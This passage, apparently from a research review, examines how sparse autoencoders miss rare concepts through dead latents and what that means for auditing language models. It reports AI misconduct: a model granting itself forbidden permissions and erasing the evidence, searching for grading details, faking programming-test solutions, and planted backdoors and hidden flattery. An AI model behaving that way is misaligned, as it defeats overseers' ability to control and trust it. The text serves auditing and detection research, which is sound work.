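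Zipf's law corresponds to an α of 0. With that value and β = 0.05, the manifold in the simulation would take up only about 2 million of the 100 million latents. α could be larger among rare concepts, because the Gemma slopes cover only the latents ranked 100th to 10,000th and firing rates only roughly track concept frequency. But on present evidence, manifolds seem unlikely to take up most of a real dictionary.

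The directions of real latents also give little sign that many latents cover a single manifold. Such latents should point in nearly the same direction as their neighbours, and few in Gemma Scope do. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents almost parallel to another latent. In one dictionary that Michaud and colleagues examined more closely, the neighbour in every such pair was dead across more than 250 million tokens. They wonder whether the SAE had started to cover a manifold and then lost one latent of each pair because of the sparsity penalty. If so, those dead latents were near-copies of working ones, and an auditor would have learned almost nothing new from them.

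### A test with 3,200 known concepts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 concepts, because nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model. Each concept was a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. The concepts' frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and samples contained 20 concepts on average. To match the data, the SAEs had 3,200 latents, with an average of 20 active per sample. A concept counted as recovered if its direction and some latent's had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

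In a second version of the data, each concept appeared in one of every 160 samples. The researchers tried four designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each reconstruct the activation on their own.

| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
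| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

On the long-tailed data, BatchTopK and JumpReLU each explained 71% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 297 concepts and JumpReLU recovered 225, almost all of them among the most frequent. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the reconstruction objective mainly guides SAEs towards frequent concepts.

The results for BatchTopK and JumpReLU are weaker evidence for this view than they seem. If BatchTopK had recovered exactly the 297 most frequent concepts, the rarest of them would have been present in about one sample in 40. It would have missed a concept present in one sample in 100, which is hard to call rare. The missing concepts would also have accounted for about 40% of the variance, so representing them would have improved the SAE's reconstruction a lot. When all concepts were equally frequent, so that there were no common ones to favour, BatchTopK and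 JumpReLU recovered just 3 concepts each. They seem to have had more general trouble finding the right directions.

TopK gives a better test, because it recovered nearly all the concepts when their frequencies were equal and less than half when they weren't. If it recovered the most frequent 43%, the rarest concept it learned appeared in about one sample in 1,100, and the 1,800 or so it missed made up only 1% to 2% of the variance. Learning all of those would barely have improved the reconstruction. This is what one would expect if the objective barely rewarded learning rare concepts.

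The explanation also depends on what the other TopK latents were doing. If they were dead, the result would fit the view that dictionaries miss rare concepts because of dead latents. If they were alive and represented mixtures or finer versions of common concepts, the objective would be a better explanation. Korznikov and colleagues don't report how many latents were dead in these runs or whether they used a loss to revive them. They report that 0.1% of latents were dead in their SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, counting a latent as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in a million. That figure is weak evidence about the artificial data, which had different numbers of dimensions and latents and different frequencies. The experiment therefore shows that SAEs can miss the rarer concepts, but not whether dead latents were responsible.

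The Gemma experiments do show that an SAE can have almost no dead latents without having learned the directions of the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with decoder directions fixed at random, so the latents could not move towards any concept. Only 0.5% of those latents were dead. These SAEs explained much less of the variance than normal SAEs (58% against 85% in one comparison), but nearly matched them on some tests of how well single latents predicted a concept.

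### What happens when there is a latent for every concept

The allocation model cannot explain why TopK missed concepts in this experiment. There were as many latents as concepts, so the model's optimal allocation gives every concept its own latent, even the rare ones. If the training objective caused the misses, it must have done so through a mechanism that the model doesn't include.

The training objective may favour latents for combinations of common concepts over latents for single rare ones. Two concepts that are each present on 5% of samples appear together on one sample in 400, whereas the median concept in the long-tailed data is present on one in about 2,200. A TopK SAE can use only 20 latents per sample, so on samples with more than 20 concepts, a latent for the pair could replace two separate ones and make room for another concept. This would help only if the SAE also learned to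 turn off the two separate latents when the combined one fired, and Korznikov and colleagues did not test for this.

Training may also fail to find the best dictionary. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some concepts appeared only together with others. In theory, the best solution for two such concepts is to merge them. None of the SAEs merged any concepts or recovered the full set. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents pointed only roughly towards the true concepts (typical best similarities of 0.5 to 0.7), and they used about ten times as many latents per sample as there were concepts present. The allocation model describes the best possible dictionary, so it can be a poor guide to what training produces.

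Changing the training method can recover more rare concepts with the same number of latents. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares several methods on data with 16,384 concepts, split into five groups by frequency, using 16,384 latents. Adding steps to revive inactive latents improved recovery over the baseline, including among rare concepts. The paper's own method, BeFOND, covered more concepts in every group. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the methods used different numbers of active latents and the comparison by frequency comes from a single training run. But revival steps should not have helped if the training objective had ruled out latents for rare concepts.

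### Results from a larger artificial benchmark

Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than the model has concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a public benchmark for this situation. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, and they recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents. Concept frequencies follow a version of Zipf's law, and an average sample contains 34 concepts. Two-thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies in which a specific concept can appear only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Some concepts also tend to occur together.

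Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched each latent to the concept it resembled most and used the F1 score to measure how well it detected that concept. The score is 1 only if the latent fires exactly when the concept is present. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, averaged about 0.88. Probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts, so a simple classifier could read the information. Concepts that are not single directions can't explain the SAEs' weaker scores, because every concept in this data is a single direction.

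In the benchmark, matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did badly at matching the true concepts, although none of their latents died. These SAEs choose their active latents one at a time, each time picking the latent that best fits the part of the input not yet reconstructed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that they were using accidental overlaps between concepts to improve the reconstruction. Their other explanation for imperfect recovery is that a dictionary with too few latents can lower its error by mixing several concepts in one latent. The allocation model assumes that no such mixing occurs, so a real dictionary may not divide neatly into common concepts that have a latent and rare ones that don't.

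These scores are less informative about which concepts are missing, because F1 is averaged over latents and a concept without a latent doesn't lower it. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, at least three-quarters of the concepts can't have their own latent. A later paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), treats the 4,096 most frequent concepts as roughly those that the SAEs learn. This agrees with the allocation model, but it is an assumption, not a result. Even when Chanin paired latents with true concepts as well as possible, the match was imperfect, with average similarity ranging from 0.56 to 0.79 across 35 SAEs.

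Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark. TopK again recovered the concepts best and Matryoshka worst, with average best similarities of 0.64 and 0.31 when each used 20 latents per sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, but in their experiments Matryoshka recovered concepts better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the reverse of what Korznikov and colleagues found. The two groups measured recovery differently, so their scores are hard to compare directly, but the reversed order suggests that training details matter a great deal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained their BatchTopK SAEs with AuxK, a loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones left out, and adapted it for their Matryoshka SAEs. The low recovery that Korznikov and colleagues found may therefore come partly from how they trained their SAEs.

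### How closely artificial data resembles a language model

Korznikov and colleagues argue that their data is easier than real activations because its concepts occur independently of one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum test, since a design that fails when every concept is a single direction is unlikely to work on a language model. But artificial data can also be harder than real activations. In SynthSAEBench, a concept's similarity to its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15, which is what a billion random concepts would have in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The same calculation gives roughly 0.36 for 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions. An average sample contains 20 of these concepts, so separating them is difficult even when none is rare. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds, in theory and in experiments, that SAEs generally fail to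 recover some concepts unless very few are present at once.

The concepts in the artificial data are also far more common than those that matter most in an audit. The rarest concept in SynthSAEBench has a base frequency of one in 2,000, so the usual 200 million training samples contain it about 100,000 times. The rarest in the data of Korznikov and colleagues appears in one sample in 316,000. By comparison, the largest Sonnet dictionary had an even chance of containing a latent for a concept that appears on about one token in 12 million. If SAEs miss concepts as common as those in the artificial data, there is little reason to expect them to do better on a behaviour that appears once in a billion tokens. But at such frequencies an SAE may also have too few examples to learn from, and neither data set can separate that problem from the effect of the objective.

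## The view that a concept without its own latent is not hidden from auditors

A missing latent matters to an auditor only if it hides a concept, and on this view it usually doesn't. Training an SAE doesn't change the language model, so any concept the model represented is still in its activations. An auditor can look for it in a combination of other latents, in the SAE's reconstruction error, or in the activations themselves.

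### Where a concept goes when it has no latent

Several latents can together identify a concept that none of them represents alone, which is called composition. For example, the latents for large non-capital cities and for New York State together identify New York City. An auditor looking for New York City can check for that pair, but one reading through the dictionary sees two unremarkable labels. A token with 300 active latents has nearly 45,000 pairs to consider.

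In absorption, a specific latent takes over some of what a general latent represents. Suppose a model adds a direction *u* to its activation for any dog, and adds a second direction *v* if the dog is a golden retriever. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An ordinary dog then gives the activation *u*, and a golden retriever gives *u* + *v*. The table shows how three dictionaries could represent the golden retriever.

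| Directions in the dictionary | Latents that fire | Sum of their values | Does the dog latent fire? | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* and *v* | 2 | 2 | Yes | None |
| *u* and (*u* + *v*)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 | No | None |
| *u* only | 1 | 1 | Yes | *v* |

The dictionary in the middle row has absorption. Its encoder scores the dog latent as $(u-v)\cdot x$, which is 1 for an ordinary dog and 0 for a golden retriever, and the golden retriever latent as $\sqrt{2}\,v\cdot x$. It reconstructs inputs as well as the dictionary above it but uses fewer latents and smaller values, so both a ReLU penalty and a TopK limit favour it. Something similar may explain why Bricken and colleagues' main latent for Arabic script did not fire on the prefix "al-", while a different latent did.

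Deception can take the place of dogs in this example, and one particular way of deceiving a user can take the place of golden retrievers. An auditor who watches only the deception latent will notice this kind of deception if it has no latent of its own, but will miss it if it has a latent that absorbs the general one. The deception latent won't show which kind of deception took place, however, because that information is in the residual.

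The residual is open to inspection too. For any direction *w*,

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot \hat{x} + w\cdot(x-\hat{x}),$$

so anything that can be read along *w* is divided between the reconstruction and the residual, and none of it disappears. An auditor could look at the tokens with the largest residuals, train a classifier on the residuals, or train another SAE on them. The new SAE would probably favour common concepts as well.

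An auditor who can name the concept doesn't need to search in any of these places. A linear probe computes a score, $w\cdot x + b$, from the raw activation $x$, and training chooses $w$ and $b$ to separate examples with the concept from examples without it. A simpler method sets $w$ to the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. Neither method uses a dictionary, so dead latents don't affect them.

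### Detecting harmful intent with and without latents

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes and SAE latents detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B. They knew what they were looking for and had 4,046 labelled prompts for training. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They also turned some into harmless tasks, for instance by asking only how many words the request contained. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training.

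The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the hardest test. (AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one.) The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. A probe that used about 20 latents could fit them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the hardest test.

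Harmful intent therefore had no good latent of its own, but a combination of latents carried the information, and the raw activations carried it more clearly. Smith and colleagues also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions. It scored at most 0.002 lower than the original probe on prompts like those used in training, but 0.048 lower on the hardest test. If these are differences in AUROC, the probe on that test went from misranking about one pair of prompts in a thousand to about one in twenty. Apparently, some of the information that made the original probe reliable on unfamiliar prompts was in the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

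The SAEs' training data may explain part of their gap to the linear probe. Google DeepMind had trained the original SAEs for this chat model on general text formatted as user prompts, without any replies from the model. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on real chats and also continued training the old ones on chats. Both approaches closed only about half the gap. The researchers suspected that the old latents were already in use and could not adapt, so they reset some of them to random values before the additional training, but this made no significant difference. Adding the prompts from the probing experiment to the SAE's training data didn't make a significant difference either.

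That last result suggests rarity was not the main problem, although the measurements were noisy and the additional training was short. Smith and colleagues think several explanations may each be partly right: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts poorly, and some relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary.

In other comparisons where the concept was known, simple methods did as well as or better than SAEs. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAE-based classifiers did no better than ordinary ones across 113 classification tasks, even when training examples were few or mislabelled. In another, by Wu and colleagues, four simple methods beat the SAE at detecting 500 concepts. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research also found linear probes better than SAEs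 at detecting deceptive behaviour.

### Latents for dangerous concepts in commercial models

Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries did have latents for many dangerous concepts. Besides those for secrecy and treacherous turns, Templeton and colleagues reported latents for biological weapons, scam emails, manipulation and self-improving AI. They usually found these latents by writing prompts about a concept and noting which latents fired, sometimes discarding those that also fired on contrasting prompts. Like Smith and colleagues, they therefore knew which concepts they were looking for.

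Some of these latents affected what the model did. When the researchers set the scam email latent to ten times its highest observed value, the model wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. When they set the secrecy latent to five times its highest value, it wrote a plan to lie to the user in its private notes. But Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring much from the existence of such latents. They were not surprised that a model trained on many stories of betrayal and killer robots represents both, and they had not shown that any of the latents was useful for safety. They considered it more important to learn when these latents activate.

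Anthropic has since studied this in its own training runs. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report, Anthropic trained an SAE on a version of the model from late in training. Researchers listed worrying concepts, such as deception and cheating on tasks, and used contrasting examples to find a latent for each. They checked samples of the model's work during training and flagged those on which a latent fired more strongly than on 99% of a comparison set. An automated system removed uninteresting cases, such as fiction about the concept, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

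In one flagged case, a latent for strategic manipulation fired while the model searched its file system for information about how its work would be scored, which it eventually found. In a case the researchers studied separately, an early version of the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have and arranged for the code to erase itself afterwards. Its stated reason for the erasure was to keep later file comparisons clean. A latent for concealed or deceptive actions fired while the model wrote the line that activated the exploit.

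In these cases, deception latents fired while the model itself was concealing something, which partly addresses the worry that such latents might respond only to stories about deception. The cases are weak evidence about rare concepts, though, because the researchers had chosen most of the concepts beforehand and the suspicious behaviour was also visible in the commands the model ran. The flagged cases also can't show how often the model did something similar without any of the chosen latents firing strongly.

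### SAE studies of known triggers

Triggered behaviour is a harder test for an SAE. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with harmless triggers planted in their training data. One three-word phrase makes the models continue an English prompt in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The researchers looked for latents that fired at the end of a trigger phrase but not on ordinary text or requests for a translation, and scored them by F1.

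In the larger of the two main models, which has 8 billion parameters, the best latents at layer 15 had an F1 of about 0.95 for both triggers when triggered examples made up 0.02% of the SAE's training data. At 1%, the scores reached 1.00. These are the best results from many SAEs with different settings. Among the SAEs trained with 0.02%, the median score for the French trigger was only 0.32, so finding a good latent depended heavily on the settings.

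Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on data without the triggers, to approximate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. At layer 15, the best latents had an F1 of 0.82 for the French trigger and 0.91 for the German one, but at layer 26 the best score for French was only 0.17. A latent can therefore respond to a trigger that was absent from its SAE's training data, at least in some layers.

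But the researchers found these latents by comparing how every latent in the dictionary responded to prompts with and without the trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could have the same SAE and not know which latent mattered. When the researchers amplified other latents from these SAEs, the model switched to French or German on more than 90% of ordinary prompts. That would not reveal a hidden trigger either, since a latent that just represents French could have the same effect.

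A probe can also miss a trigger if it is trained on the wrong concept. Antoun and colleagues cite earlier work on Gaperon in which the signal from the French trigger passed through the middle layers in directions that ordinary language probes don't detect. So an auditor who correctly suspected that something made the model switch to French could have trained a probe for French and still missed the signal in those layers.

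Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for latents shared by different backdoors, which are triggered behaviours that someone has planted in a model. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a copy with a backdoor, then ranked the latents of an existing SAE by how much their average values differed between the two. Five latents were among the top ten for at least two of three backdoors: one that unlocked harmful answers, one that made the model useless without a password, and one that made it output a menacing phrase.

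They then tested these latents on four backdoors they had not used to select them. Suppressing one of the latents reduced the trigger's success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misclassify a text's sentiment and by 79% for one that made it give unsafe advice to users from a certain country. For the other two, the reductions were 44% and 42%. If backdoors often share latents, a dictionary doesn't need a separate latent for each trigger, and low coverage of individual triggers matters less.

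Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on ten latents selected from a single backdoor. It recognised triggered prompts for backdoors it had not been trained on, and did so better than a classifier based on raw activations. Smith and colleagues found the opposite for harmful intent. Such a classifier could raise an alarm when a user enters an unknown trigger, but it would not tell an auditor the trigger beforehand. The researchers also needed a known trigger and a clean copy of the model to build it.

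### Audits that began without a known target

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs help an auditor that hasn't been told what to look for. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It could question the target model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and an automated judge counted the audit as a success if any of them described the behaviour. They ran 16 audits for every combination of target and tool.

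The SAE tool recorded the target's activations on 50 general prompts and listed the 50 strongest latents on each token. To reduce noise, it left out tokens whose latents had no common theme. This filter may also have removed the most useful evidence for finding a rare concept, such as a token on which one revealing latent fired among 49 unrelated ones.

With questions alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another language model to write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that SAEs provided little benefit for any type of target. Their three most informative examples have different explanations:

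- **Opposition to AI regulation.** On one version of this model, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without tools and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. None of these had to represent the hidden behaviour exactly.
- **Faking solutions to programming tests.** Some models wrote code that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The SAE showed the auditor a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was directly relevant, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.
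- **Flattering Anthropic's researchers.** Some models gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Neither the SAE nor any other tool that used the model's activations helped. The 50 general prompts probably included nobody from Anthropic, in which case a latent for this behaviour would have had no occasion to fire.

For the last behaviour, when the auditor could make the model write the user's side of a conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. This supports the view that auditors can uncover a rare behaviour without a latent for it, and here they didn't need a probe or the model's activations either. But other models were harder to audit, and on the hardest, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage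 points. The models had also learned their behaviours from data made for that purpose, and such behaviours may leave clearer traces than ones that develop gradually.

The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a case in which the behaviour was not planted. Anthropic's researchers noticed that a version of the model sometimes seemed aware, during training, of how its work would be graded. To measure this, they applied a natural language autoencoder, which is trained to describe activations in words, to 50 random tokens from each transcript. For some kinds of coding task, its descriptions often mentioned a grader even though the model had written nothing about one.

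Such descriptions can be invented, so the researchers checked them with probes. They made each probe from two short prompts, one saying that the assistant was writing code and the other adding that the code would be graded. In tasks where grader awareness was common, the probes gave higher scores to the transcripts that the descriptions had identified. The researchers also tried and failed to measure grader awareness with SAEs. They suggest that either the SAEs had no relevant latents or the procedure for interpreting latents was inadequate. They think both problems probably arise because grader awareness is a complex concept made up of other concepts.

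This case supports the view because the information was available even though the SAEs didn't help find it, and because the probes needed only a few written sentences, not recordings of a model known to be thinking about its grader. An auditor can therefore build a probe for a behaviour that nobody has yet observed, as long as someone can describe it. Short prompts don't always work this well. When Templeton and colleagues made probes for Sonnet from a few examples, they could not tell what any of the probes represented from the texts that activated it most strongly.

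### What a dictionary adds when nobody knows what to look for

Someone still has to think of a concept before describing it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have done poorly on tasks in which the researcher supplies the concept and well on tasks in which the researcher wants a list of candidate concepts. For example, an SAE can suggest which topics make people click on a headline. They also describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues in which a language model wrote a line of verse ending in "it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

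Smith and colleagues had a similar experience, even though their overall results were negative. One of the latents that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to detect question marks. This led them to notice that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting questions. They corrected the data, which probably made their linear probe more reliable too.

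Open-ended searches can also turn up latents that seem worrying. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet questions such as what being Sonnet is like, and discarded the latents that also fired on a question about the weather. The remaining latents included ones for saying "I'm fine" insincerely, being trapped, and AI escaping human control. The researchers cautioned that the last of these doesn't imply bad intentions, since a model might use the concept of harmful AI to explain that it is trained to be harmless.

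Peng and colleagues point out that this kind of search can work even with unreliable latents. Once a latent suggests a concept, researchers can label new examples and test whether the concept matters. But this test catches only false leads. A concept without a latent never becomes a candidate, and nothing in the list shows that it is missing.

An SAE that misses rare topics loses little in a study of which topics influence clicks, because a topic has to occur in many headlines before anyone can measure its effect. But a hidden objective may matter even if it appears once in a billion tokens, and the coverage results from Sonnet suggest that a dictionary of any current size would probably have no latent for it. Peng and colleagues' argument is therefore least convincing for the rarest concepts, although the audit of the model that opposed AI regulation shows that more general latents can sometimes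 lead auditors toward the right answer.

Tools other than SAEs can now also suggest concepts nobody asked about. The natural language autoencoder does so without a fixed list of latents. In *AuditBench*, a similar tool that answers questions about activations helped the auditor identify the opposition to AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with 8 for the SAE. Anthropic relied mainly on its natural language autoencoder when it investigated suspicious transcripts for the Claude Mythos 5 card. It is unclear whether these tools pick up rare concepts better than SAEs do, and their descriptions can be false.

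### Missing latents and overlooked latents

An auditor using an SAE can miss a concept because no suitable latent exists or because one exists but the auditor hasn't found it. More alive latents might solve the first problem but could worsen the second by giving auditors more latents to search. With labelled examples of the concept, researchers can distinguish the two problems by training detectors on different parts of the activation.

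| What detects the concept in labelled examples | What this implies |
|---|---|
| A single latent | The latent exists, and the audit overlooked it |
| A probe on the reconstructions, but no single latent | The concept is spread over several latents |
| A probe on the raw activations, but not on the reconstructions | The information is at least partly in the residual |
| No linear probe | This layer doesn't represent the concept in a form that a linear probe can read |

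The Gaperon triggers belong in the top row, because good latents existed but finding them required the trigger. Harmful intent falls between the second and third rows, because a combination of latents detected it fairly well but a probe on the raw activations detected it better. Grader awareness is unresolved, because Anthropic's researchers could not say whether the latents were missing or their search had failed.

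The coverage figures for Sonnet may also count some existing latents as missing, because the test considered only the five most strongly active latents. In another experiment, Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set each active latent to zero in turn to measure its effect on the answer, Sacramento. A latent for the Los Angeles Lakers had one of the five largest effects but was the 70th most strongly active on the prompt, and the one for California was 97th. Only three of the ten most strongly active latents were among the ten with the largest effects.

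A search for overlooked latents should include those that count as dead, because a latent that fires only on a trigger would be among them. Such a latent would still fire on labelled examples that contain the trigger. A dead latent that doesn't fire on those examples isn't a detector for the concept, though it could have become one with different training.

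## Which latents die, and whether they would have served rare concepts

Dead latents do more damage to an audit than their number suggests if training tends to kill latents that have started to learn rare concepts. If death is unrelated to what a latent might have learned, dead latents only make the dictionary smaller, and it lacks the rare concepts that any dictionary of that size would lack. Many latents are dead before training begins, for reasons unrelated to any concept. There is more reason to suspect a bias against rare concepts among latents that die later, and some latents that count as dead still work.

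### Latents that start out dead

Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. On the language model GPT-2, almost no latents were dead. On AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure, 72% to 98% were dead, depending on the training run. The rate also varied by layer. In the protein model ESM3, it went from over 80% in the early layers to under 20% in later ones. Since the SAEs had the same settings, the difference had to come from the activations.

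In the layers with many deaths, a few dimensions of the activation have a large value that hardly changes from one input to the next. To see what this does, let μ be the mean activation and $w_i$ the encoder weights of latent *i*. The biases are zero at the start of training, so the latent's score is

$$a_i = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

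The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal varies. Suppose one dimension is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent that starts with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets a shift of +10, and one that starts with a weight of −0.01 gets a shift of −10. The signal has a standard deviation of about 1, so it practically never exceeds the 10 needed to offset the negative shift, and the second latent is dead.

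The severity of the problem depends on the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. Because the initial weights are random, the shifts of different latents follow a bell curve around zero, and this curve is γ times as wide as the curve of the signals. Over *N* inputs, the largest signal is about *C* standard deviations above zero, where *C* is 4.26 for the 100,000 inputs that Simon and colleagues checked. A latent whose shift is further below zero than that never has a positive score. With Φ as the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, the share of such latents is

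$$P(\text{score never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also be among the *k* highest of *n* scores on at least one input. When γ is large, the latents with the largest shifts win on almost every input. The score needed to fire is then roughly the shift that only *k* of the *n* latents exceed, which gives

$$P(\text{never among the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right).$$

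The table applies both formulas to an SAE with 8,192 latents and a *k* of 64, for which $t_k$ is 2.42. The last column includes the latents in the middle column.

| γ | Score never positive | Never among the 64 highest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

However large γ becomes, the two shares cannot exceed 50% and 99.2%. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15. For GPT-2 it is below 1, where the first formula predicts at most one dead latent in 100,000. (The second formula is accurate only above about 3.)

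Simon and colleagues compared γ with death rates at the start of training across 454 model-layer combinations. The rank correlation was 0.82 for latents whose score was never positive and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top *k*. On artificial data, where they could set γ directly, deaths always rose with γ, and subtracting the mean before training prevented nearly all of these deaths in every model but one. The first formula predicts too many deaths when activations contain extreme values. In one layer of ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8 standard deviations above zero instead of 4.3, so some latents that the formula predicted would be dead fired on a few unusual inputs.

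In this account, a concept's rarity does not affect which latents start dead. A latent's initial weights are random, and the offset that kills it is nearly the same on every input, whether a given concept appears on one token in ten or one in ten million. A latent that starts dead has never represented anything, so its death reduces the dictionary's capacity without removing a particular concept.

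### How many of these latents recover

In experiments on artificial data with a γ of 20, latents that were dead only because their scores fell outside the top *k* revived within about 200,000 training steps, as the scores of the latents in the top *k* shrank. Latents whose scores were always negative could revive only as the shared bias, $b_{\text{dec}}$, absorbed the mean. After 2 million steps, the bias had absorbed about 90% of the mean, but only 50–70% when γ was 30 or more.

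The absolute size of the mean matters as well as γ. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and both started with about 98% of latents dead. But AlphaFold3's mean is 160 times as large, so the bias has to move much further. After the same amount of training, 98% of AlphaFold3's latents were still dead, compared with 83% for ESM3.

Some active latents also die during recovery, when their scores fall below zero as the highest scores shrink. At a γ of 20, Simon and colleagues counted about one such death for every two revivals, and at 30 or more, deaths and revivals roughly cancelled out. Unlike latents that start dead, the latents that died during recovery had been receiving gradients and might have begun to learn a concept.

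The activation mean may matter little for an audit of a language model. Simon and colleagues managed to train SAEs without any dead latents on every language model they compared, although the models were small and the SAEs had only 8,192 latents. The mean also poorly explains the dead latents in the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. All three were trained on the same layer, so γ was the same, and the share of latents that start dead in a ReLU SAE doesn't depend on how many there are. Yet 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest, and even an unlimited γ could make only 50% start dead. Differences in recovery might explain part of the gap, but many of the dead latents probably died during training.

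### Activations that vary in only a few directions

Even with the mean removed, latents can start dead if the activations vary mainly in a few directions. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measures this concentration with effective rank. It is calculated like the perplexity of a codebook, but uses each direction's share of the total spread instead of each code's share of the inputs. The effective rank equals the number of dimensions when activations vary equally in all of them.

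A layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. In several families of models, the attention output had an effective rank of about 60% of its dimensions, while the figure was about 90% for the MLP output and the residual stream.

In Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues found the most dead latents in the SAEs for attention outputs, in all layers, and for the MLP outputs of the last two layers. These activations also had the lowest effective rank. When they trained their own SAE with a million latents on attention outputs, 87% of the latents were dead over 10 million tokens. Korznikov and colleagues found only 0.1% dead in their SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. A death rate therefore means little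 without the size of the dictionary and the part of the model the SAE was trained on.

Wang and colleagues leave open how low rank causes latents to die. Simon and colleagues offer an explanation based on the DNA model Evo1, in which 4 of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance. If a latent lines up with those four, its scores vary widely, so it often reaches the top *k*. Other latents' scores barely vary, and 73% of the dictionary started dead even after they subtracted the mean. When they gradually evened out the variance across directions, the share of dead latents fell steadily to zero.

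It is less clear that this cause of death is unrelated to how rare a concept is. A concept of length *m* present on a small share *p* of tokens adds a variance of about $pm^2$ along its own direction. That is 0.01 for a concept of length 1 on 1% of tokens, but 0.0001 for one of length 10 on one token in a million. If a model represented rare concepts in directions that nothing else used, latents pointing in those directions would be among the first to lose the competition. Under superposition, though, rare concepts probably share their directions with common ones, which would give the latents enough variance to compete.

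Directions with little variance could also matter for rare behaviours. Wang and colleagues recovered 99% of the language model's performance with only 39% of the dimensions of the attention output, but that is an average over ordinary text. A behaviour that appears once in a billion tokens could depend entirely on the other 61% without affecting that average. Their remedy for dead latents starts every latent in the high-variance directions. They report that the resulting dictionary covered the remaining directions as well as before, but this doesn't measure whether it covered rare concepts.

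### Latents that die during training

A sparsity penalty can kill latents that were alive at the start. Simon and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on an image model after removing the mean, so none of the latents started dead. With the strongest of four penalties, about 80% died during training.

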